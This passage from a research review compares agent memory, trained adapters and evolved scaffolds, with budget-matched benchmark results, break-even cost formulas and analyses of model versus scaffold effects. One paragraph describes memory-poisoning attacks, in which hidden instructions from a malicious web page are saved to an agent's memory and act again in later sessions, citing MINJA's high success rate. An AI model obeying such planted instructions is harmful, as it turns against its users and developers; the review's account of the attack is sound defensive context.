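Xu and colleagues illustrate this with modular arithmetic. The rule is to multiply two numbers, add a secret constant c, and take the remainder after division by a prime. Suppose the prime is 101 and the agent has seen that 7 and 12 give 89. Since 7 × 12 is 84, a learner that knows the form of the rule can work out from this one example that c is 5, and then calculate the answer for every other pair. Xu and colleagues assume that a frozen language model would have low accuracy on unseen pairs, because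 such models are bad at modular arithmetic.

The example also shows that the assumption is fragile. An agent that knows the form of the rule and can run Python could work out c from one stored case and compute the rest. It could also save the finished formula as a skill and then need no stored cases. The theorem matters only if there is a rule to learn, since otherwise training would generalise no better than storage. The model must also be unable to infer that rule from examples or apply it reliably from a written statement. Xu and colleagues suggest that recent clinical protocols and a company's own legal conventions meet these conditions. That is plausible, but the value of a has to be measured in each case.

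Xu and colleagues acknowledge that better prompting, better retrieval or a rule worked out in context can raise *a* until the bound no longer applies. The mathematics for the training half requires a "suitable learner", and fine-tuning a language model may not qualify. They report no compute-matched test on frontier models but propose one, in which an agent meets concepts only separately over many sessions and then has to combine them. The test would compare stored cases, written rules, trained weights and a mixture on the same budget.

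The number a describes the model and its scaffold together, and a better base model should usually raise it. Two models that know nothing about the rule may start with equally poor scores, but after storing 95 of the 190 pairs, one with a = 0.5 can reach at most 75%, while one with a = 0.8 can reach up to 90%. The stronger model gets more from the same notes because it can generalise from them. By contrast, stored answers that a model only has to look up add most for a model that would otherwise have got those questions wrong.

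Memory can replace a stronger model most easily when tasks are similar enough that the agent can simply look up what to do. When the agent must extend its notes to new combinations, memory is more likely to complement a stronger model than to replace it. An evolver can make substitution easier by writing down the rule instead of the individual cases, because the weaker model then only has to apply the rule.

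### Finding the note and acting on it

The theorem assumes that the agent perfectly recalls everything it has stored, which real agents do not. Xu and colleagues compare agent memory to a diary. Someone who writes a lesson in a diary benefits only if they later open it, and only if the new situation reminds them of the old one. They also cite a well-known finding that physics novices group problems by surface features, such as whether a ramp is involved, while experts group them by principle, such as conservation of energy. A system that searches for similar wording may likewise miss a note about the same principle in a different setting.

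In the phone experiments, most of the benefit depended on how notes were retrieved. Wu and colleagues normally selected notes by comparing the current state of the app with its state when the note was made. Procedures retrieved this way added 5.2 points, but the same procedures added only 1.3 when the system chose them from the wording of the task alone. Random notes from other apps lowered the score by about 1.6 points. Agents do not always have access to an app's internal state, but matching on the elements visible on screen instead lowered the score by only 0.7 points.

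Retrieving more and relying on the model to pick out what is relevant works for some tasks but not others. *Harness the Memory* (2026) compared 11 memory methods with three base models and found that none was consistently best. Broad retrieval helped with factual questions about long histories, but in tasks that require a series of decisions, too much retrieval could hurt performance by distracting the model from what mattered for the next action.

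The model must then act on what it reads. Wu and colleagues replayed individual decisions with and without a retrieved note, and the note changed the action 42% of the time. This figure doesn't measure how often the model followed the note, because a note can also confirm what the model was about to do. The agent may also never load a relevant skill, or load it and abandon it partway through.

Habits acquired in training can interfere with a model's use of notes. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues trained models on one version of a set of apps, then gave them a newer version and notes about the changes. They examined the first step at which the two versions required different actions. For items that had rarely recurred across tasks, the models followed the note 52% of the time. For items that had recurred often, the figure was 43%, and in 36% of cases the models did something that fitted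 neither version. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger model's habits might be harder to override because it has had more training, or whether it might be better at recognizing when a note overrides them.

An agent that reliably follows its notes will follow bad ones too. If it reads a malicious web page and saves its hidden instructions to memory, an attack that would have ended with the session can return in later ones. Xu and colleagues cite MINJA, an attack that got its instructions into agents' memories 98.2% of the time. Developers can at least inspect and delete a written note, which is easier than removing a bad lesson from a model's weights.

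### Keeping experience in context or in weights

Training the experience into the model would remove the need to find and follow a note. But scaffold evolution takes little compute because the weights stay fixed, and training would give up that advantage, so it matters how much better or worse training works than notes.

Tu compared the two routes on a task where the simulated arm had to come within 5 cm of a cube. The base model, Gemma-4-31B, wrote a lesson after each attempt. At the start of each new attempt, it received the lessons and opening images from similar earlier attempts. Tu then trained several adapters, which are small sets of added weights, on the resulting records and gave each version 100 attempts. Tu registered the hypotheses and main tests before any training, which is still uncommon in this field.

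One adapter succeeded 15 times without retrieval and 49 times with it, a gain of 34 points with identical weights. This result is exploratory because Tu had not registered it as a main test. The registered test compared the same 49 successes with 26 for an adapter trained on both the lessons and the actions. It confirmed a 23-point advantage for retrieval, although the two versions also differed in their adapters. In a follow-up, the base model with no adapter succeeded 48 times when it could read the stored lessons, so training added no detectable benefit.

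Training on the lessons was also no better than training on the actions alone, with 26 successes against 25. Tu leaves open whether lessons can be trained into a model, because the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the ten-point effect it was designed to find, and the training set contained just 992 good steps. On the harder task, where the store held 100 lessons instead of 547, retrieval added 6 points, which could have been due to chance.

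Tu argues that the adapters learned the average correction and applied it everywhere, whereas the retrieved lessons led to a different correction in each situation. Consistent with this, the arm's first moves varied more between attempts when the model had lessons to read. The study provides little evidence about whether small models can match larger ones, because every version used the same 31-billion-parameter base.

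Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, reported the opposite ranking. Their system stores an agent's own attempts alongside demonstrations by a stronger model, and trains an adapter on them. Before it removes any notes from retrieval, it tests the skill concerned. The trained model without the notes has to do about as well on reserved examples as the original model with them, and it must also clear a minimum score. Skills that fail the test keep their notes. With Qwen3-8B as the base model, Yang and colleagues compared this system with versions that used only one route:

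| Benchmark | Fixed weights, with notes | Trained weights, no notes | Full ENGRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter (survival game) | 26.9 | 30.8 | 34.2 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 82.1 | 85.1 | 90.3 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 75.0 | 78.6 | 83.4 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 64.2 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 50.6 | 51.5 | 53.7 |
| FinQA (financial calculations) | 64.0 | 66.9 | 69.3 |

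Training alone beat notes alone on all six benchmarks, by 0.9 to 3.9 points, and combining them beat both. The margins are modest, and the two methods did not use equal resources. Training for ALFWorld took 5,004 updates, while its retrieval store started with 19 records. Yang and colleagues describe the experience behind the versions as matched, but these settings make it hard to tell whether the notes held as much useful information as the training data. They also trained the local checkpoints from a single random seed, so the results do not show how much scores would vary between training runs.

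The release test itself has stronger support. On HotpotQA, three of five skills passed it, and the system withdrew 331 of 600 records from retrieval. Its score on held-out questions was 70.9, against 71.1 with every record available. Withdrawing the same number at random lowered the score to 67.6, and withdrawing nearly all of them straight after training lowered it to 66.8. Some of the experience had moved into the weights, but finishing the training did not guarantee that a particular skill had moved.

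Wu and colleagues' results help explain why the two studies disagree. They put the same items either in the context or in the weights and found that the better place depended on the kind of item. Procedures added 5.2 points as notes in the context and 1.0 through training. Facts about what must be true before an action will work added 5.0 and 0.8. The locations of screen elements did better in the weights, as did lessons about failed actions, though by a smaller and less certain margin. In general, the weights were better for knowledge that recurs across unrelated tasks, and the context was better for knowledge that applies only in a particular state. Tu's lessons were corrections for particular situations, which may be why they worked only as notes.

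Using both context and weights raised success on the simulated phone by an average of 14.1 points, 4.7 more than putting everything in context and 5.2 more than putting everything in the weights. An agent with fixed weights therefore misses some of that gain, but it can still use procedures and preconditions, which worked best as text and are what an evolved skill usually contains.

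## Holding compute, tokens and feedback equal

A team could spend the money it uses to collect written notes and evolve a scaffold on a larger model or extra attempts at each task instead. To show that the notes caused an improvement, a study needs a matched budget, in which every method gets the same attempts, tokens or money, and the same feedback.

### What a comparison has to control

A fair comparison equalises six things, or at least reports them:

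- the tokens each system uses per task once it is in service
- the tokens that went into the search for the scaffold, including the candidates that failed
- whether each method sees test results, and whether it sees them before or after it settles on an answer
- which model acted as the evolver
- the time limit and the hardware
- whether the search had access to the tasks behind the final score

Scaffolds that use similar numbers of tokens can differ widely in cost. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) evolved a scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol three times, from the same 49-line program and on the same training tasks. The three runs used similar numbers of input tokens, but one cost $203 and the others $624 and $650. Providers charge much less for input that repeats the start of an earlier request, because they can reuse the computation. In the two expensive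 runs, the evolved scaffold trimmed old material from the history before every call, which changed the text near the start of each request and let the provider reuse only 25% to 33% of the input. In the cheap run, the scaffold trimmed the history only when it grew too long, and the provider could reuse about 90%. The evolver's instructions did not mention cost.

An agent's score also depends on which model writes its scaffold (the evolver). In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the solving model and changed only the evolver. Each evolver started from the same plain scaffold and could use up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. On 448 held-out tasks, the solving model scored 29.7 with the plain scaffold, 35.9 with the scaffold Gemma-4-31B wrote and 46.3 with the one GPT-5.6 Sol wrote. The evolver cost from less than $1 to more than $500 per run. A weak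 model that catches up with a strong one may therefore be relying on a scaffold that a strong model wrote, and its costs should include what that model charged to write it.

### Memory limits and crashed machines

Agents that compile software or train models need memory and processor time, and an attempt can fail because the machine ran out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* isolates this effect by running one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings. In the strictest setting, each task got exactly the resources that the benchmark recommends, and the system killed any task that exceeded them. The loosest setting had no cap, and the score was 6 points higher.

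Raising resources to about three times the recommended level mainly reduced crashes. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the change in score stayed within noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that level, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4. Agents could now install large packages or run test suites that needed a lot of memory. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some language models start by installing the usual Python data-science packages, and a small machine runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library and succeed.

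The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the RAM raised the score by 1.54 percentage points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads below 3 percentage points unless the evaluation configurations are documented and matched. A 3-point lead on Terminal-Bench, which has 89 tasks, amounts to fewer than three tasks.

Hardware can also change how useful a scaffold looks. An instruction to avoid heavy packages would probably raise scores on a small machine and do little on a large one. A study does not control for hardware if it evolves its scaffold on one cluster and takes the stronger model's score from a public leaderboard.

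### When a search pays for itself

Suppose the search for a scaffold costs E, once, and a team then uses the result on N tasks. The smaller model with its evolved scaffold costs c_s to run on each task, and the larger model costs c_L. Spreading the search over all N tasks, the evolved system costs

c_s + E/N

per task, against c_L for the larger model. The two are equal when

N = E / (c_L − c_s)

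If a search costs $2,000 and each task costs $0.20 with a smaller model and $0.60 with a larger one, the savings from using the smaller model cover the search after 5,000 tasks. The search would add about $22 per task if the team used the scaffold only on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, and two cents per task if they used it on 100,000.

The formula assumes that both systems solve the same share of tasks. If the smaller one solves a share p_s and the larger one p_L, it makes more sense to compare the cost of each solved task, and the break-even point becomes

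N = E / (c_L × p_s/p_L − c_s)

With p_s at 65% and p_L at 80%, the search in the example needs about 7,000 tasks to break even instead of 5,000. If the term in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself. This can happen when the evolved scaffold makes the small model use so many tokens that it loses its price advantage. This version still ignores the cost of cleaning up after failures, which can exceed the cost of the tokens.

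El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, measured a break-even point of this kind. They compared the cost per correct answer of automatically designed agents with that of the best agent in a small hand-designed library. On MMLU and on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the automated search for a design paid for itself after about 15,000 questions. It never did on the other two datasets. On one of these, MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, the search raised accuracy from 38.4% to as much as 53.5%, but that did not make up for the higher cost of running the designed agents. These experiments compared one scaffold with another, so they do not give a break-even point against a larger model.

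More recent searches can be cheap. In Xu's experiments, a complete five-round evolution cost between $23, for GLM-5.3-Flash, and $650, for the most expensive GPT-5.6 Sol run. At the example's saving of $0.40 per task, those searches would break even after 58 and 1,625 tasks. Attempting the training tasks accounted for nearly all of the cost, and the editing sessions for less than 10%, so running fewer attempts is the surest way to make such a search cheaper. The break-even figures hold only if the scaffold stays useful for N tasks. A team that has to evolve the scaffold again for each new model pays E each time.

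### Extra attempts against extra size

Researchers compared extra attempts with larger models before they compared either with evolved scaffolds. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether a small model that works longer on each question could match a model about 14 times larger when both used the same total computation. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 on competition mathematics.

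A larger model takes more computation both to train and to use. Let T be the computation for training the small model, and I the computation for answering all the questions it will ever get, once each. A model M times larger needs about M(T + I). For the same total, the small model can use k times its normal computation on each question:

T + kI = M(T + I)

k = M + (M − 1) × T/I

With M = 14, a small model gets 14 times its normal computation if it is used so heavily that the computation spent on training hardly matters. It gets 27 times if training and use take equal computation, and 144 times if training takes ten times as much as use.

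Snell and colleagues found that the small model with extra computation often did better than the large one on easy and intermediate questions. On harder questions, the result depended on how heavily the models would be used, and on the hardest ones extra computation barely helped. They trained the small model to revise its own answers and another model to check individual steps, so the weights were not entirely fixed. They also matched the amount of computation to each question's difficulty, which they estimated from 2,048 sampled answers per question, but they did not count the computation used to generate those samples.

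Later work questioned how the budget should be measured. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that one long chain of reasoning used tokens more efficiently than several shorter chains followed by a majority vote, but the parallel version reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster. *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?* (2025) makes the broader objection that methods in this field generally optimise computation rather than the cost of the whole system. A comparison at "equal budget" therefore needs to specify the unit, since a method that uses tokens more efficiently can still take longer.

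### Four ways to spend five attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied the same question in agents in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They point out that earlier studies of scaffold evolution had not compared it with trying again on the same budget. They gave four methods the same bare scaffold, with a single command-line tool, and a budget of five rounds. The tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0.

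Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts at a task and picks one. Sequential refinement makes five attempts in turn and gives the model a summary of the previous attempt before each new one. Scaffold evolution attempts every task once per round, and after each round an evolver model revises a single scaffold shared by all the tasks. The fourth method, which Wang and colleagues call harness scaling, evolves a separate scaffold for each task, based on the previous attempt at that task. The solving model was also the evolver throughout.

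Each method ran with and without the benchmark's tests. Without them, parallel sampling had the model judge its own five samples, and the other methods used their latest attempt or scaffold. When the tests were available, parallel sampling, sequential refinement and per-task evolution could return any attempt that passed. Scaffold evolution used the test results to revise the scaffold and to choose the best version. All scores are averages over two runs. The three columns for individual models show results without tests.

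| Method | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average, no tests | Average, with tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 76.9 |
| Scaffold evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Per-task evolution | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 | 75.5 |

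Without tests, parallel sampling improved all three models' scores. Scaffold evolution scored slightly below a single attempt on average, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than 5 points. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since GPT-5.4 mini's single-attempt score with the same scaffold was 59.4 in one experiment and 56.9 in the other.

The results with tests understate how well scaffold evolution did, because parallel sampling could check five finished attempts against the tests and keep one that passed, while the evolved scaffold's score of 69.7 comes from attempts without that check. If a task counts as solved when any of the five attempts passes, scaffold evolution scores 79.0, 3 points below parallel sampling.

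The equal-budget comparison also ignores reuse of the scaffold on future tasks. Parallel sampling needs five attempts at each new task, while a finished scaffold needs one. The two methods use about the same compute on 89 tasks, but on 10,000 new ones the evolved scaffold would use roughly a fifth as much. This saving matters only if the scaffold helps with tasks it was not evolved on.

Wang and colleagues tested this by evolving scaffolds on 45 of the benchmark's tasks, choosing the best version on 10 others and measuring it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2 before and after. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With Opus 4.6 and ten rounds instead of five, the held-out score went from 63.3 to 63.0. The test gives no sign of an overall gain, but it is small enough to have missed a gain of a few points. A single success or failure across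 two runs of 34 tasks moves the score by about 1.5 points.

### What the weaker model gained

Without tests, GPT-5.4 mini started 15.9 points behind GPT-5.4. Scaffold evolution raised its score by 1.9 points, closing about 12% of the gap. Parallel sampling raised it by 3.5 points, closing about 22%.

When GPT-5.4 also used parallel sampling, the gap between the two models was 16.3 points, slightly wider than at the start. When both used scaffold evolution, the gap narrowed to 8.4 points, but mostly because GPT-5.4 got worse. The narrower gap therefore does not show that scaffolding successfully substituted for a stronger model.

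Parallel sampling with tests raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 56.9% to 74.1%. That closes about 91% of the gap to a single attempt by GPT-5.4 and beats a single attempt by Opus 4.6. All runs used the same bare scaffold. If a study gave a weak model an evolved scaffold and five tries with tests, but gave a strong model one try without tests, it could therefore credit the scaffold with a gain that came from the retries.

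### Why the edits helped so little

The edits themselves were sensible. In the shared scaffold, the evolver usually began with written rules, such as producing the required files early and copying fragile data before changing it. When the rules stopped helping, it added code that warned the model about its remaining turns or prevented it from finishing with files missing. In per-task evolution, the evolver mostly recorded facts about that task.

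The compile-compcert task, for instance, asks the agent to build a C compiler that depends on a particular version of the Coq proof assistant. The first attempt failed after the agent installed the wrong version. The evolver recorded the right version, allowed commands to run longer and corrected the order of the steps, and the third attempt passed. Anthropic's engineers had found that the task also became much easier with more RAM, so a success could be due to either better notes or more RAM.

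Wang and colleagues argue that a competent agent could rediscover most of these facts within a single attempt, so storing them saves time but rarely turns a failure into a success. The hardest tasks stayed unsolved, and the accumulated text lengthened every prompt. They also suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may depend little on the scaffold, because a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks that models can solve.

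Xu's results challenge that last suggestion. On 29 held-out tasks from the same version of Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each, the evolved scaffolds raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 66.7% to an average of 84.7% and GLM-5.3 from 50.6% to 63.2%. But Xu's starting program passed the full output of every command to the model, however long, and set no time limit on commands. Across the five benchmarks Xu used for evolution, almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's gain came from attempts that had previously crashed or run out of time. OpenAI's engineer-built Codex scaffold reached 78.2% on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, so much of the evolved scaffold's gain may have come from fixes that a commercial product already includes. Xu did not test whether extra attempts with the starting program would have done as well.

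When an attempt ends in an infrastructure failure, Wang and colleagues count it as unsolved, while Xu runs it again. This choice could affect a score at the error rates Anthropic saw under strict limits, although most of the attempts that crashed there would have failed anyway.

### Choosing among noisy candidates

Anyone searching for a scaffold has to choose which candidate to keep, and a small benchmark makes that choice unreliable. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will on average be nearly 7 points too high, and that apparent gain will vanish when that candidate is retested.

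In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) used three automatic methods to design scaffolds for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. They chose each method's best scaffold using questions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, then tested it on the 2025 questions. All three chosen scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy on the 2025 questions. They also did worse there than a simple majority vote, which asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. The majority vote's accuracy fell by only about 5%, so harder questions explain only part of the scaffolds' drop.

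Retesting the most promising fifth of the candidates before making the final choice fixed much of the problem. With this step, even random sampling of scaffolds found one that did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers. Gideoni and colleagues recommend reporting final results with confidence intervals, on the equivalent of at least 300 questions, counting repeats.

They also compared methods of searching for better solutions to nine open-ended mathematics problems, such as packing 26 circles into a square, with a budget of $20 per method for each problem. They tested ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate system that evolves programs, against two simple alternatives. The first asked a model for many independent programs and kept the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems. The second generated programs in batches, showing the model a random selection of earlier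 ones that had run, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its results could have been unlucky, and the searches were for mathematical constructions, not agents. Even so, the results are a strong reason to include simple sampling in any such comparison.

Comparisons between scaffolds should also control for expert knowledge in the prompt. With its usual prompt, which contains hints about good packings, ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in three out of three runs. With a prompt that had little expert advice, it did so in one out of three. If an evolved scaffold's prompt is full of expert hints and its rival's is not, part of the difference in their results is due to the hints.

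El and colleagues found that the evolver may not learn much from earlier designs. The best agents averaged 52.2% on new questions when the evolver was given every previous agent, and 55.2% when it was given only the best designs so far. They averaged 55.9% when it was given only the starting library, which made each design an independent sample.

### More search, lower scores

A larger search budget gives a method that evolves scaffolds more chances to find an improvement, but also more chances to accept a candidate that scored well by luck. *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares its method, HarnessLens, with three others. All started from the same three existing scaffolds, used the same small DeepSeek model and drew on 30 training tasks from each of four benchmarks, which cover retail service, banking questions, terminal work and database queries. The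 scores are averages over held-out tasks from those benchmarks.

| Method | Maximum search budget | OpenCode | Codex | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | none | 41.8 | 40.9 | 45.5 |
| Self-Harness | 4,800 attempts | 40.0 | 41.4 | 42.0 |
| Meta-Harness | 660 attempts | 40.4 | 39.2 | 44.7 |
| HarnessFix | 300 attempts | 44.6 | 41.6 | 48.0 |
| HarnessLens | 200 attempts and model sessions | 47.5 | 44.1 | 49.7 |

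The method with the largest budget scored below the untouched scaffold in two of the three cases. HarnessLens had the smallest budget and did best. For each proposed edit, it picks tasks that the edit should affect, checks whether the agent's behaviour changed as intended, and then repeats the check on a mostly new set of tasks. In 19 recorded decisions, HarnessLens kept five edits, while a rule that accepted any edit that raised the score would have kept ten. One rejected edit had raised the score on its small test batch by 50 points, but nothing in the records linked the newly solved tasks to the edit.

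Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the table does not compare equal amounts of computation, since they counted attempts and model sessions, which can differ greatly in length. They also ran each final scaffold only once on each held-out task, and they were testing their own method. The table is fairly good evidence that a larger search does not guarantee a better scaffold, but weaker evidence about how the four methods rank.

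On the held-out terminal tasks, HarnessLens left the score unchanged in two of the three scaffolds, much as Wang and colleagues found. It did better on database queries, where it raised OpenCode's score from 37.5% to 45.8%. Several of the training queries failed in the same way, so one correction could help with many of them, while the terminal tasks had much less in common.

### Games where evolution came out ahead

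Wang and colleagues thought evolution might do better on tasks that were hard enough to leave room for improvement, had unfamiliar rules and gave detailed feedback along the way. They tested this on two sets of games, this time starting from well-engineered scaffolds.

The first was the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, with a limit of 2,000 moves per game. To score each level, the number of moves a person needs is divided by the number the agent needs, and the result is squared, with a cap slightly above human level. An agent that takes twice as many moves as a person scores 25%. Wang and colleagues started with VISTA, a scaffold for visual games, with its memory switched off. They then let the agent keep notes, and finally let it write its own skills and tools as well.

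| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Evolving notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Evolving notes, skills and tools | 77.5 | 38.2 |

The tools made a large difference. In one game, the agent has to match small symbols that may appear rotated or reflected. GPT-5.6 Terra misread the symbols' size. With notes alone, it recorded conclusions based on that misreading and tried one combination after another, solving one of six levels in 1,415 moves. When it could write tools, it corrected the misreading with a short program that read the exact pixels and compared the symbols in every orientation, and it finished all six levels in 256 moves.

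The budget was equal in moves but not in tokens. With the full scaffold, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 260 calls per game to read, write or run parts of it, and these calls did not count as moves. The result shows that the agent used its moves much better, but not that it did so with the same amount of computation.

The weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, did not catch up either. It scored 38.2 with the full evolving scaffold, below the 43.3 that Opus 4.8 reached with the fixed one. When both models switched from the fixed scaffold to the evolving one, Opus's lead grew from 22.2 points to 39.3. Both scores rose by about 80%, but Opus gained twice as many points. Newer models also leave less room for improvement, since VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with Claude Opus 5.0.

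The second set consists of five tasks from a benchmark called EdgeBench. Each asks the agent to write a program that plays a complex game, such as a dungeon crawler or a theme-park simulator, and to keep improving it for 12 hours. The evolver revised the scaffold at regular intervals, and its editing time counted towards the 12 hours. GPT-5.4 scored 45.9 with a fixed scaffold and 49.8 with an evolving one, which put it ahead of Opus 4.8 with a fixed scaffold, at 48.3.

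That 1.5-point lead is based on five games, each run twice. Most of GPT-5.4's gain came from the theme park game, where its score rose from 36.2 to 50.0, and evolution slightly lowered its score on two of the others. Without the theme park game, Opus 4.8 with the fixed scaffold would have stayed ahead by about a point. The gap to close was also small, since the models started only 2.4 points apart. When Opus 4.8 also had an evolving scaffold, it scored 54.7 and led GPT-5.4 by 4.9 points, about twice the starting gap.

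In both sets of experiments, the agent evolved its scaffold while playing the same game that produced its score. They show that an agent can learn a difficult task as it goes, but they do not test whether the scaffold from one game would help with another.

The time limit also affected which scaffold scored higher. After two hours, GPT-5.4 averaged 32.8 on EdgeBench with an evolving scaffold and 41.0 with a fixed one. The two were about level after four hours, and by six hours the evolving scaffold led by about 4 points.

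## How much of an agent's score comes from the model and how much from the scaffold

A team that wants a better scaffold can choose from dozens of existing ones instead of evolving its own. Researchers have run many of these scaffolds with many different models, so we can compare how much scores vary between scaffolds with how much they vary between models. If changing the scaffold usually moves a score by a few points and changing the model moves it by 40, choosing a better scaffold will rarely make up for a much weaker model.

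Researchers have studied the contributions of the model and the scaffold in two ways. In a scaffold swap, they keep the model and tasks fixed and change only the scaffold. They also analyze runs that teams have submitted to a public leaderboard, each of which pairs a model with a scaffold. This statistical approach estimates how much of the variation in ability is associated with the model, how much with the scaffold and how much with the particular pairing. A swap gives a cleaner comparison, but a leaderboard covers far more models and scaffolds.

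### Splitting the variance of a leaderboard

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, borrowed a method from educational testing. Agents take the place of students, and tasks take the place of exam questions. Apart from a constant, the equation is

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

The pair effect is the part of a score not explained by the model effect, which is the same in every scaffold, or the scaffold effect, which is the same for every model. For example, among ten scaffolds that Bulut compared on SWE-bench Verified, one built by the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its highest average score, 53%. GPT-4o scored only 26% in that scaffold, although it reached 38% to 39% in two others.

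The method estimates the variance of each effect across the leaderboard, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each share in the table is one effect's variance divided by the sum of all three variances. The bootstrap intervals in brackets show how far the shares could move by chance.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
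| SWE-bench Verified, 35 crossed runs | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |

The first two rows differ so much because models and scaffolds are confounded in the full SWE-bench data. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. If a company submits its own model in its own scaffold and neither appears anywhere else, the data can't show whether a high score comes from an excellent model in a mediocre scaffold or the reverse. The method then divides the credit mostly according to its starting assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold appears with at least two models.

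Between the full data and the crossed runs, the scaffold variance fell only from 1.19 to 0.85, while the model variance tripled from 1.66 to 5.11. Had the model variance stayed at 1.66, the scaffold's share would have been about 30%, not 14%. Some of the tripling may come from separating models and scaffolds properly, and some may come from greater differences among the ten remaining models. A share of variance depends on which agents are included, so adding a few very weak models to a leaderboard would lower the scaffold's share without changing any scaffold.

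The Terminal-Bench result is better supported because more than half of the 55 models appear in several scaffolds, and most runs include five attempts at each task.

Bulut also tested the method by hiding runs and predicting their scores. On SWE-bench Verified, 36 hidden runs each paired a model and a scaffold that both appeared in other runs, but never together. Predictions based on both the model and scaffold effects missed by 7.4 points on average, while predictions based only on the average score of the model's other runs missed by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, the errors were 4.1 points with both effects and 4.9 with the model's average alone. Knowing which scaffold was used therefore adds little to a prediction when the model's usual score is already known.

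None of this is a controlled experiment, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together, and a team that can afford the best model may also have the best engineers. The model and scaffold names also leave out differences between submissions. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found three submissions that all paired EPAM's scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

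### Why another analysis ranks the scaffold equal to the model

*How good is your harness?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also analysed Terminal-Bench 2.0 but reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that picking the best scaffold raises the score about as much as picking the best model. It also found that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others, which agrees with Bulut's pair effect.

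Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Variance squares differences, so the smaller of two effects looks even smaller by comparison. Bulut's figures for Terminal-Bench imply that, on a task an average agent solves half the time, a model one standard deviation better than average would raise the chance of success to about 82%, and a scaffold one standard deviation better than average would raise it to about 62%. The scaffold's gain is roughly a third of the model's, even though its share of the variance is less than a tenth of the model's.

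The gain from picking the best scaffold or model also depends on the extremes, while variance depends on every scaffold and model. Liu and colleagues estimated an effect for each of 10 scaffolds and 7 models on SWE-bench Verified that overlap enough to compare. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points from worst to best, and the model effects spanned 47.9. By that measure the scaffold looks nearly as important as the model, although in Bulut's crossed runs from the same leaderboard it accounts for 14% of the variance. Liu and colleagues warn that their ranges are not shares of variance, and one very bad scaffold can widen a range considerably.

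The scaffold that appears best may also have been lucky, because many scaffolds were run only once or twice. Bulut's method limits this problem by pulling poorly measured effects towards the average. Taking every estimate at face value would give the best scaffold more credit.

The measured split between model and scaffold depends at least as much on which models are compared as on the statistical method. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and listings. Each task starts with a folder of messy files, and an agent passes only if it meets every requirement, including the safety ones. The December 2026 version covers 84,600 attempts. The best and worst models in the same scaffold were typically 47.9 points apart, compared with 8.3 points for the best and worst scaffolds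 with the same model. Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the gap between models was 7.9 points, smaller than the 9.6-point gap between scaffolds.

The first comparison slightly exaggerates the model's role, because 18 models will usually span a wider range of scores than five scaffolds simply because there are more of them. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, correcting for this would cut the ratio from nearly six to a little under four. The second comparison understates the model's role, because it includes only the five highest-scoring models, whose scores are bound to be close.

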